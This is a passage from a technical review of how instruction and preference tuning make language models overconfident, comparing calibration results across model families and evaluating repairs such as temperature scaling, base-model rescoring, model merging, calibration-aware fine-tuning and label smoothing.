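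Base models also often begin with filler instead of an answer, even when the prompt asks for a short reply. The top token may then not be part of an answer, so its probability doesn't measure confidence in a wrong answer. This could explain part of the difference between base and tuned models.

The measurements cover only a small share of all errors, between 3% and 10% for the tuned models. Yeom and colleagues also report that 16% to 47% of the tuned models' errors occurred even though the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2. This larger share rose with model size in both families. In about four-fifths of these cases, however, the model's first token matched an accepted spelling and the answer went wrong later, as when the model writes "Adam Levine" but the answer is Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model was close to answering "Adam Smith", so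 the 16% to 47% figure probably overstates how often models came close to the right answer.

Tuning also concentrates an answer's probability on one of its spellings. In the tuned Llama models, the most probable accepted token had a median of 76% of the right answer's probability at 1B and 99% at 70B, compared with 66% and 81% in the base models. A large tuned model therefore concentrates probability on one wording as well as one answer, even on questions it gets wrong.

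A larger model's errors can be easier to detect even when it makes them with more confidence, because its confidence in right answers can rise even more. In Plaut and colleagues' study, for example, tuned Llama 3 70B had a higher AUROC than the 8B version. But a confidence threshold chosen for the smaller model may let through a larger share of the larger model's errors, so an operator who switches to a larger model should choose the threshold again.

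### Comparing families

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested three models of similar size from different developers. They rescaled the probabilities of the possible answers to sum to 1 and measured ECE and entropy on three multiple-choice tests. The table shows the results on MMLU, with entropy as a fraction of its maximum. An entropy of 1 means all the options are equally likely, and 0 means one option has all the probability.

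| Model | Accuracy, base / tuned | Entropy, base / tuned | ECE, base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% / 71.7% | 0.43 / 0.13 | 0.044 / 0.213 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% / 59.7% | 0.68 / 0.33 | 0.012 / 0.223 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% / 68.4% | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.005 / 0.059 |

Qwen and Mistral answered almost exactly the same share of questions correctly before and after tuning, so their higher ECEs cannot come from a change in accuracy. Llama's probability distributions narrowed much less, and it remained fairly well calibrated. On the other two tests, which cover school science and commonsense questions, entropy also fell and ECE rose for all three models. ECE rose by only 0.005 to 0.044 on the science questions. All the models got at least 80% of these right, which leaves little room for overconfidence.

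The difficulty of a test can affect ECE more than it affects confidence. Tuned Qwen 2.5 7B has an ECE of 0.21 and a confidence ceiling of 0.93 in this study, compared with 0.45 and 0.88 on the harder MMLU-Pro in Hu and colleagues' study. The model may therefore have been more confident on the easier test, despite its lower ECE there.

Results for the same model on the same test can also differ greatly between studies. Tuned Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 0.059 on MMLU here, but in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study its ECE is 0.118 without the chat template and 0.167 with it. These differences are as large as many differences between families, so a ranking of families is only meaningful within one study.

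Within each study, the families do come in a consistent order. At similar sizes, Gemma 3 loses more calibration than Qwen 2.5 on MMLU-Pro, and more than Qwen3 on MMLU. Llama 3.1 loses less than Qwen3 in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study, and less than Qwen 2.5 on all three of Proskurina and colleagues' tests. Ansari's random-number task gave the same order for tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with Gemma the most concentrated and Llama the least. This agreement across such different tasks suggests that the order doesn't depend mainly on the questions.

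### An earlier study of metrics and tasks

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found a fairly stable ranking of models, but the effect of tuning could depend on how they measured it. They tested pairs of base and tuned models from Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen, using expected calibration error (ECE) and static calibration error, which also accounts for the options the model did not choose.

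They scored each option in three ways, using the score of its letter, the sum of the scores of all the tokens in its text, or the lowest of those token scores. The last method was meant for questions whose options share most of their wording. If the options are "2.2×10¹¹ kg" and "2.2×10¹⁴ kg", the sum mostly reflects tokens that both contain, while the lowest-scoring token is more likely to be one that differs.

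When calibration was measured by ECE with the summed scores, tuning appeared to improve it in some cases, including Llama 3 8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. Static calibration error rose or barely changed in the same cases. With the lowest-scoring token, static calibration error fell by 1% to 6% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two commonsense tests. With the answer letters, it rose for every model on every test. Oh and Hwang consider static calibration error with the answer letters the strictest of these measures and conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration.

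That conclusion is well supported for answer letters, but it does not make the other results wrong. Ranking options by the probability of their full text gives a different confidence score, and tuning may harm that score's calibration less on some tests. Nearly all the more recent comparisons use letters, so they provide little evidence about full-text scores.

In the ranking by answer letters, OLMo 7B changed most and Qwen2 72B changed least on every test. The models have similar architectures, so Oh and Hwang attribute the ranking mainly to the data and algorithms used in tuning. This is plausible, but the ranking uses percentage changes, which can be very large when the base model has hardly any error. For example, after tuning, the MMLU ECE of Proskurina and colleagues' Llama model rose about twelvefold to 0.059, and their Qwen model's rose about fivefold to 0.213. Llama had the larger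 percentage increase even though its final ECE was lower.

A developer's later models may behave quite differently from its earlier ones, so a result for one generation should not be applied to the whole family. OLMo 7B topped the ranking in 2024, but its successor OLMo 2 had the smallest fall in branching factor in Yang and colleagues' comparison with the Llama models. Branching factor measures concentration, not calibration, so these results do not prove that the newer training was better for calibration.

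### Mistral as an exception

Mistral's tuned models were a notable exception to the polarization that Müller and colleagues found in many tuned models' answer letters.

Proskurina and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since the ECE of their Mistral model rose from 0.012 to 0.223 on MMLU. Huang and colleagues also found that a tuned Mistral 7B made many more confident errors than its base model. But Müller and colleagues tested later Mistral models, including Mistral Nemo, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral may have changed its post-training, or the prompts may have made the difference. To find out, someone would have to test the old and new models with the same prompts.

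The Mistral exception shows that a model can learn to follow instructions without polarizing the probabilities of its answer letters. Mistral has not published its full training recipe, so it is unclear which part makes this possible. Müller and colleagues' comparisons are also less direct for some other families. They compared base Llama 3.1 70B with the tuned Llama 3.3 70B, and they left out base Gemma 3 27B because the answer letters were not among its 20 most likely tokens.

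The researchers also found that ECE was much higher on mathematics and GPQA than on MMLU. They suggest that token probabilities capture uncertainty about facts but not uncertainty that builds up over several steps of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that models get fewer hard problems right when they have to answer immediately. If their confidence stays near 1, this lower accuracy raises ECE.

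An online hobby project informally illustrates these differences with maps of the world. Someone asked tuned models whether each point on a grid of latitudes and longitudes was on land or water, and coloured the point by the rescaled probability of "Land". The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. The 7B model produced smooth blobs in roughly the right places for some continents, and the larger models produced recognisable outlines.

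A third-party fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B produced a noticeably more confident map than the standard version. Several Mistral models produced maps with similar outlines but very different patterns of confidence. Models with similar knowledge of geography can therefore differ in how confident they appear. The project included no base models or calibration scores, so we can't tell from it how much of the confidence came from instruction tuning.

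### Reasoning models

Müller and colleagues tested six reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and recorded the probabilities of the four answer letters at the point where the answer begins. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral were polarized, like most ordinary tuned models. The reasoning version of Qwen3 and two DeepSeek-R1 models kept their probabilities spread out and were calibrated about as well as the base models, sometimes better.

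Müller and colleagues connect this difference to how the models reason. They observe that gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one option early, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 consider several and express doubt about them. Because the results cluster by provider, they hypothesize that differences in training are responsible, but six models from four providers are too few to confirm this.

The result for Magistral is particularly uncertain because the model rarely finished its reasoning. The researchers stopped it after 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to answer with the letter it considered most correct. That sentence could itself push the model towards a single option. If the polarization is real, one provider, Mistral, has models on both sides of the divide.

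DeepSeek made the study's two R1 models by distillation, training a 70B Llama model and a 32B Qwen model on reasoning written by the full R1 model. The distilled models' spread-out answer probabilities seem to conflict with the results on branching factor, where distilled Llama models were the most concentrated. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives a branching factor of 1.23 for both the 8B and the 70B distilled models, compared with 1.31 and 1.28 for the ordinary tuned versions. The distilled 8B model was also the least sensitive to decoding settings among the 8B models. It lost about 10% of its accuracy when sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, half as much as the ordinary tuned version lost.

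These findings are compatible because the branching factor is an average over every token in the response, and the answer letter is only one token. In Müller and colleagues' experiment with long answers, the distilled Llama 70B wrote an average of 1,290 tokens per response on MMLU. A branching factor of 1.23 corresponds to an average entropy of $\ln 1.23 \approx 0.207$ nats per token, or about 267 nats per response. If the answer letter's probability went from being entirely on one option to evenly split across four, the total would rise by only $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats, and the branching factor would rise from 1.230 to about 1.231.

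A model with a low branching factor can still have many possible responses, because small amounts of uncertainty at each token add up over a long text. The ordinary tuned Llama 3.3 70B generated an average of 484 tokens on the same questions. If its branching factor were 1.28, the value for tuned Llama 3 70B, its total entropy would be about 119, less than half that of the distilled model. The distilled model's next token is usually easier to predict, but it generates so many more tokens that its reasoning can go in more directions.

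The probability of the final answer letter depends mostly on how the reasoning ends. If the reasoning reaches a conclusion, the corresponding letter is almost certain, but if it ends without deciding between two options, such as B and D, their letters can have similar probabilities.

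## Which repairs restore calibration, and at what cost

Temperature scaling is the usual repair for an overconfident tuned model, but it needs questions with known answers and hardly changes which answers get the highest confidence. If the base model is public, its probabilities can be used in place of known answers, because it is usually well calibrated on familiar kinds of question. Other repairs retrain the tuned model or alter its parameters, which can also change its answers.

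### Fitting a temperature to the base model

A handful of labelled questions is too few for ordinary temperature scaling. A model that is right 70% of the time will answer five out of five questions correctly about 17% of the time, and the best temperature for those five is then zero. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by fitting the temperature to the base model's probabilities instead of to the right answers.

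For each task they arranged five questions in every possible order, which gives 120 prompts. In each prompt, four questions came with their answers as worked examples, and both models answered the fifth. The researchers then chose the temperature that brought the tuned model's distribution over the answer letters closest to the base model's:

$$\min_T \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\,\|\,p^{T}_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

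If a question has two options and the base model gives one a probability of 0.70 while the tuned model gives it 0.99, applying a temperature of about 5.4 to the tuned model makes the two agree. Choosing the temperature to match the base model in this way, using five questions, was the only method tested that improved the tuned Llama 2 70B's calibration on all seven tasks. Ordinary temperature scaling with the same five questions worsened calibration on some tasks. A fixed temperature of 2.5 for every task did fairly well, though the best temperature varied widely between tasks.

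The method goes wrong when the two models prefer different answers. If the tuned model gives B a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.20, matching the base model would require a very high temperature, even though B may be correct. A 2025 method called DACA therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same letter. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested DACA on MMLU, where it reduced the ECE from 0.107 to 0.047 for tuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.257 to 0.070 for tuned Qwen 2.5 7B.

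### Letting the base model score the answer

DACA works only for multiple choice. Tan and colleagues wanted a confidence score for short answers in the model's own words, so they had the base model score the tuned model's answer directly. The tuned model answers the question as usual. The software then gives the base model the same question followed by that answer, and records the probability the base model assigns to each token of the answer. The confidence is the average:

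$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The base model generates no text, so the answers and their accuracy stay the same. The repair requires one extra pass through a second model of the same size.

The table gives the ECE before and after this re-evaluation. The last column shows temperature scaling with labelled answers.

| Tuned model and test | Own probabilities | Scored by base model | Temperature scaling with labels |
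|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.130 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SQuAD | 0.601 | 0.322 | 0.097 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.257 | 0.039 | 0.226 |

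Using the base model to recalibrate removes most of the calibration error on TriviaQA and MMLU, and larger models end with less error. For Qwen 2.5 72B on TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.209 to 0.044. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, about half the error remains, and labels help much more there.

Averaging over tokens may explain part of what remains. If the base model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.99, the average is 0.78, but the probability of the whole answer is only 0.38. Most of the doubt about a name is often in its first token, so including the later tokens in the average understates that doubt. The base model's own calibration also limits this method. On the census task described earlier, base models' scores were too close to 0.5, and this method would reproduce that error.

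Labelled temperature scaling did surprisingly badly for Qwen on MMLU, scoring 0.226. DACA, which also fits a single temperature but without labels, reached 0.070, so the poor result probably has more to do with how Tan and colleagues calculated the score than with temperature scaling itself.

On TriviaQA, the base model's scores must separate Llama's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as temperature-scaled scores do, because the Brier scores were 0.172 and 0.170 respectively, at nearly the same ECE. On MMLU, the base model's scores gave a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.180 for DACA. The ECEs were again close (0.038 and 0.047), which suggests that most of the difference comes from the base model's scores ranking the answers better.

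Tan and colleagues also show that accepting only answers that score above a given threshold yields higher accuracy with their scores than with the tuned model's own. This is weaker evidence of better ranking because their scores are lower overall, so the same threshold accepts fewer answers.

### Reading confidence from activations

The second version of the method avoids running the base model on every answer. It starts from the tuned model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally for each token. The output layer turns the last of these, the final hidden state, into logits.

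Tan and colleagues ran the base and tuned models on the same questions and answers, and recorded each model's final hidden state at every token. They then trained a linear map to predict the base model's hidden state $h^b$ from the tuned model's $h^p$, by minimising the squared error $\|Wh^p + b - h^b\|^2$. When the tuned model answers a new question, the method applies the map to its hidden states, passes the result through the base model's output layer, and averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The tuned model still writes its answer from its original hidden states. Training needs questions but not their correct answers, and the method adds very little computation per token.

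The linear map worked nearly as well as the full re-evaluation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE was 0.039 on TriviaQA and 0.034 on MMLU. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.139 on TriviaQA and 0.089 on MMLU. A three-layer network in place of the linear map did slightly better on average, but its ECE for Llama on TriviaQA was worse, at 0.153.

This result is relevant to the dispute over whether post-training destroys information. The map receives only the tuned model's hidden states, so whatever it recovers about the base model's confidence must still be in them. Even if Müller and colleagues are right that some models' letter probabilities have become useless, those models' activations could still be informative. Tan and colleagues tested only factual questions, so it is unclear whether the result holds for long reasoning.

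They also trained the map on one set of questions and tested it on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, the map's average ECE hardly changed, while temperature scaling's rose by 0.089. Temperature scaling depends on the model's accuracy on the questions used to fit it, and TriviaQA is much easier than Natural Questions. Even with labels from a somewhat different task, though, temperature scaling had a lower error than the map, which uses no labels. Averaged over the four sets of free-form questions, temperature scaling's ECE was about 0.06 when fitted on the same set and about 0.15 when fitted on another, while the map's was about 0.20 in both cases.

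### Merging the base and tuned models

All these methods leave the tuned model as it is. Merging produces a new model whose parameters lie between those of the base and tuned versions. In its simplest form,

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

so $\lambda = 0$ is the base model and $\lambda = 1$ the tuned one. Jang and colleagues used the same idea to show that tuning narrows the distribution. Hu and colleagues used it as a repair, mostly with a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of parameters instead of a straight line. It needs no training and no graphics processor, and the merged model costs no more to run than the original.

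The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B across the full range. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count. The mathematics problems are those at the hardest level of a competition set.

| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.6% | 0.063 | 29.4% | 22.6% |
| 0.3 | 44.9% | 0.110 | 40.7% | 26.3% |
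| 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.148 | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| 0.7 | 45.8% | 0.192 | 55.8% | 32.3% |
| 0.9 | 45.0% | 0.277 | 56.8% | 35.8% |
| 1 (tuned) | 43.1% | 0.451 | 71.4% | 49.0% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that, on MMLU-Pro, the halfway model is more accurate than either parent and has a third of the tuned model's calibration error. Their results also show that the shares of instructions it follows and mathematics problems it solves each fall by 20 percentage points. Merging in even 10% of the base model lowers Qwen's scores by about 15 points on IFEval and 13 on mathematics.

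Larger Gemma models lose much less. At $\lambda = 0.8$, Gemma 3 27B has an ECE of 0.312 instead of 0.478 and scores 2.8 points higher on MMLU-Pro, but it loses 5 points on IFEval and 1 on mathematics. This trade is reasonable for some uses, but an ECE of 0.312 is still far too high to read the probabilities as chances of being right.

If calibration is the only goal, temperature scaling is a better choice than merging, because it doesn't make the model worse at anything. Merging makes more sense if more varied output is also a goal. A merged Gemma 3 12B, for example, predicted how groups of people would answer survey questions better than either parent did. Hu and colleagues warn that merging may weaken safety training. The merged model needs its own tests in any case, because a good result at one setting is weak evidence of a good result at the next. With straight-line merging, Qwen 2.5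 7B scored 50% on IFEval at $\lambda = 0.5$, 33% at 0.6 and 57% at 0.9.

### Training on questions with known answers

He et al. found early evidence that a model can learn to answer in the right format without becoming overconfident. They fine-tuned Llama 1 13B on a task with replies such as "(A)". When the loss covered only the opening bracket, the model learned to reply with a letter but got no training on which letter to choose. Its calibration on MMLU stayed close to the base model's when the base model was given worked examples. When the loss covered the letter, the model became overconfident. Format is easy to separate from content in multiple-choice answers, but nobody knows how to separate them in open answers, where the same words carry both.

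Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, further train a model that is already overconfident. They trace the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which preference optimisation makes a model favour a response more strongly than people do. If 60% of people prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$, a collapsed model might give $y_w$ 99% of their combined probability. Xiao and colleagues propose that this effect carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer letter whether or not it is right, although they did not test the carry-over separately. Their proposal fits the DPO experiments described earlier.

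The repair, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains each model on 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other tests, with the correct letter as the target. The loss, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, so the model learns to be less confident on questions it tends to get wrong. An extra term for calibration made little difference and was left out.

A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raises accuracy further but brings back some overconfidence. It therefore adds a calibration term, which is recomputed over several rounds. In each round, the software sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and uses that accuracy as the target confidence for the chosen letter. If the model is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is between 0.9 and 1, the next round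 lowers its confidence on those questions towards 0.70. The model reached 90% accuracy without the calibration term, but its calibration was poor. Training on the calibration term alone moved the model towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy and an ECE close to zero.

The table shows the results for Tülu 3, the DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Xiao and colleagues chose it because they found that Meta's own tuned version was already fairly well calibrated. The new test is ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data.

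| Method | ECE, same tests | Accuracy, same tests | ECE, new test | Accuracy, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.195 | 62.3% | 0.121 | 78.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 62.3% | 0.068 | 78.1% |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.024 | 64.1% | 0.069 | 80.0% |
| Version with calibration term | 0.090 | 83.4% | 0.081 | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning clearly beats temperature scaling on the tests used for training, but the two are equal on the new test. When Xiao and colleagues scored all four options instead of only the top answer on the original tests, temperature scaling had the lower error for all four of their models. The 21-point accuracy gain in the last row shrinks to 2 points on the new test, so most of the gain is specific to the training sets. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the originals in comparisons of ordinary chat responses, so the training seems to have done little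 harm elsewhere.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between their two versions with a theory of two regimes. They define a target model $\pi^*$, the most accurate model that still has zero ECE. A less accurate model is in the calibratable regime, where it can reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy. For a well-trained model there, the error is at most twice the shortfall in accuracy:

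$$0 \le \mathrm{ECE} \le 2\,\bigl(\mathrm{ACC}(\pi^*) - \mathrm{ACC}(\pi)\bigr)$$

A model more accurate than the target is in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable.

This limit is not strict, as the hypothetical Model 3 from the first section shows. Any model can reach zero ECE at its present accuracy by giving that accuracy as its confidence in every answer. No model can then be more accurate than the most accurate calibrated one, so the non-calibratable regime is empty. The experiments do show a trade-off, but it comes from this way of training, and an operator could still apply a temperature afterwards.

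### Label smoothing

A developer who has not yet tuned the base model can try to prevent the overconfidence with label smoothing, which spreads a share $\beta$ of the target probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. With $K$ tokens, the correct one gets $1 - \beta + \beta/K$ and each of the others gets $\beta/K$. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) prove in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that label smoothing acts approximately as a penalty on the average gap between the largest logit and the rest.

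With the ordinary target, a wider gap always lowers the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$ and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the best gap is about 14. This limit alone can do little for exam questions, because a gap of 14 still gives an answer letter a probability above 0.99999 after rescaling. The benefit probably comes from tokens that are harder to predict, where the penalty competes with weaker evidence from the training data.

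Huang, Lu and Zeng fine-tuned the base Llama 3 8B on three instruction datasets and measured the results on MMLU.

| Training data | Accuracy, ordinary / smoothed | ECE, ordinary / smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 63.8% / 63.6% | 0.113 / 0.073 |
| Tülu 3 | 65.1% / 64.6% | 0.050 / 0.012 |
| OpenHermes | 65.4% / 64.6% | 0.038 / 0.016 |

Smoothing improved calibration every time and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The choice of data mattered just as much, since OpenHermes without smoothing gave a lower calibration error than Alpaca with it. The error fell most for Gemma 2 2B on OpenHermes, from 0.353 to 0.016.

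These models had only supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation usually comes next and adds further overconfidence, and the experiments do not show how much of the benefit would remain afterwards. Xiao and colleagues tried label smoothing on their DPO-trained Llama, where it lowered the ECE only from 0.195 to 0.190.

Smoothing also did little for the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3. Huang, Lu and Zeng explain this with a lower bound on entropy, which is higher for models with a small hidden state and a large vocabulary. They argue that such models cannot become very confident, so there is no overconfidence to remove. This explanation fits other small models poorly. Gemma 3 1B has an even larger vocabulary, yet its tuned version had an ECE of 0.66 on MMLU-Pro. Tuned Qwen3 1.7B put 0.99 of its probability on one number when asked for a random one. The bound evidently allows considerable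 overconfidence, so the weak effect in small Llama models needs another explanation.

Memory is a more practical obstacle. Smoothing needs the logits of every token in the vocabulary, which standard memory-saving code avoids storing. For a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma 2 2B, the loss calculation took 28 gigabytes in the ordinary implementation and about 1.2 gigabytes in the researchers' custom implementation.

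*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* extends the experiment to other languages. After training on data in widely used languages, models also became more confident in Yoruba, but not more accurate. Smoothing reduced this overconfidence without any Yoruba training data. On a 42-language version of MMLU, it lowered the average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on Tülu 3 from 0.073 to 0.038. On a harder test in 29 languages, ECE fell only from 0.163 to 0.148. The base model already had an ECE of 0.143 on that test, so little of the error came from tuning.

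### Training on stated odds

Researchers can also train directly against concentration. In a 2026 experiment, they trained 12 tuned models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and gpt-oss families to draw numbers from distributions named in the prompt. The distribution determines the correct probability of every next token. For a uniform draw from 1 to 30, written digit by digit, the first digit should be 1 with probability 11/30, because 11 of the 30 numbers begin with 1. After a first digit of 1, the model should stop with probability 1/11 and write each possible second digit also with probability 1/11. One version of the training used these probabilities as targets. Another trained the models on numbers sampled from the distribution, treating them as ordinary text.

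Both versions came much closer to the requested probabilities, even for six types of distribution that were not in the training data. The improvement also carried over to requests in ordinary language. When Qwen3 14B was asked for a random weekday, the share of Wednesdays fell from about 80% to about 40%. The four cities that Gemma 3 27B had named most often fell from 74% of its answers to 15% with the first version and 24% with the second. The main drawback was lower accuracy on school mathematics.

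This repairs the narrowing on tasks where the prompt calls for variety. The experiment did not test whether the probability of a factual answer became a better predictor of whether the answer was right, so it does not show that this also repairs confidence.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

Someone who uses a model through a company's interface usually cannot retrain it or see its activations. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found a repair that needs only the model's replies. The user starts a new conversation and sends the question, the model's earlier answer and a request for a confidence level in a single user turn. The researchers report that this improves calibration by up to 26%.

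The method requires one extra request per answer and leaves most of the calibration error. In their experiments with the chat template, stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.608, which a 26% reduction would lower to about 0.45. The lower ECE does not by itself show that the new scores are better at identifying wrong answers, and the method does not improve the probabilities of answer letters.

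### Access, labels and ranking

The repairs differ at least as much in what they require as in how well they work. The last column shows whether each repair makes confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Repair | Labelled answers | Access to the tuned model | Base model | Better ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Yes | Token probabilities | No | Hardly any change |
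| Temperature fitted to the base model | Only in the worked examples, if any | Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Hardly any change |
| Base model scores the answer | No | Text of the answer | Full model, for every answer | Probably on MMLU, little on TriviaQA |
| Linear map from activations | No | Activations | Full model once, then its output layer | Probably on MMLU |
| Merging | Only to choose $\lambda$ | Parameters | Parameters | Not measured |
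| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Yes, 3,000 questions | Parameters | No | Not measured |
| Label smoothing | Ordinary instruction data | Developer must redo the tuning | Parameters | Not measured |
| Training on stated odds | No | Parameters | No | Not measured |
| Answer in the user's turn | No | Replies | No | Not shown |

Most studies of repairs report ECE and accuracy but not AUROC, so they don't show how well the repaired scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, which matters most for abstention and routing. A repair that only lowers overall confidence can help an operator estimate how many accepted answers will be wrong, but the operator could have found a working threshold without it by testing the model on labelled questions. If a model's scores no longer rank its answers, a useful repair has to draw on another source of information, such as the base model, the activations or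 repeated samples.

Scoring by the base model requires nothing from the tuned model except the answer. If a company offers only text from its own fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a customer can still download Meta's base model and score the answers with it. For models such as GPT-5.2, whose base versions are not public, only the developer can do this.
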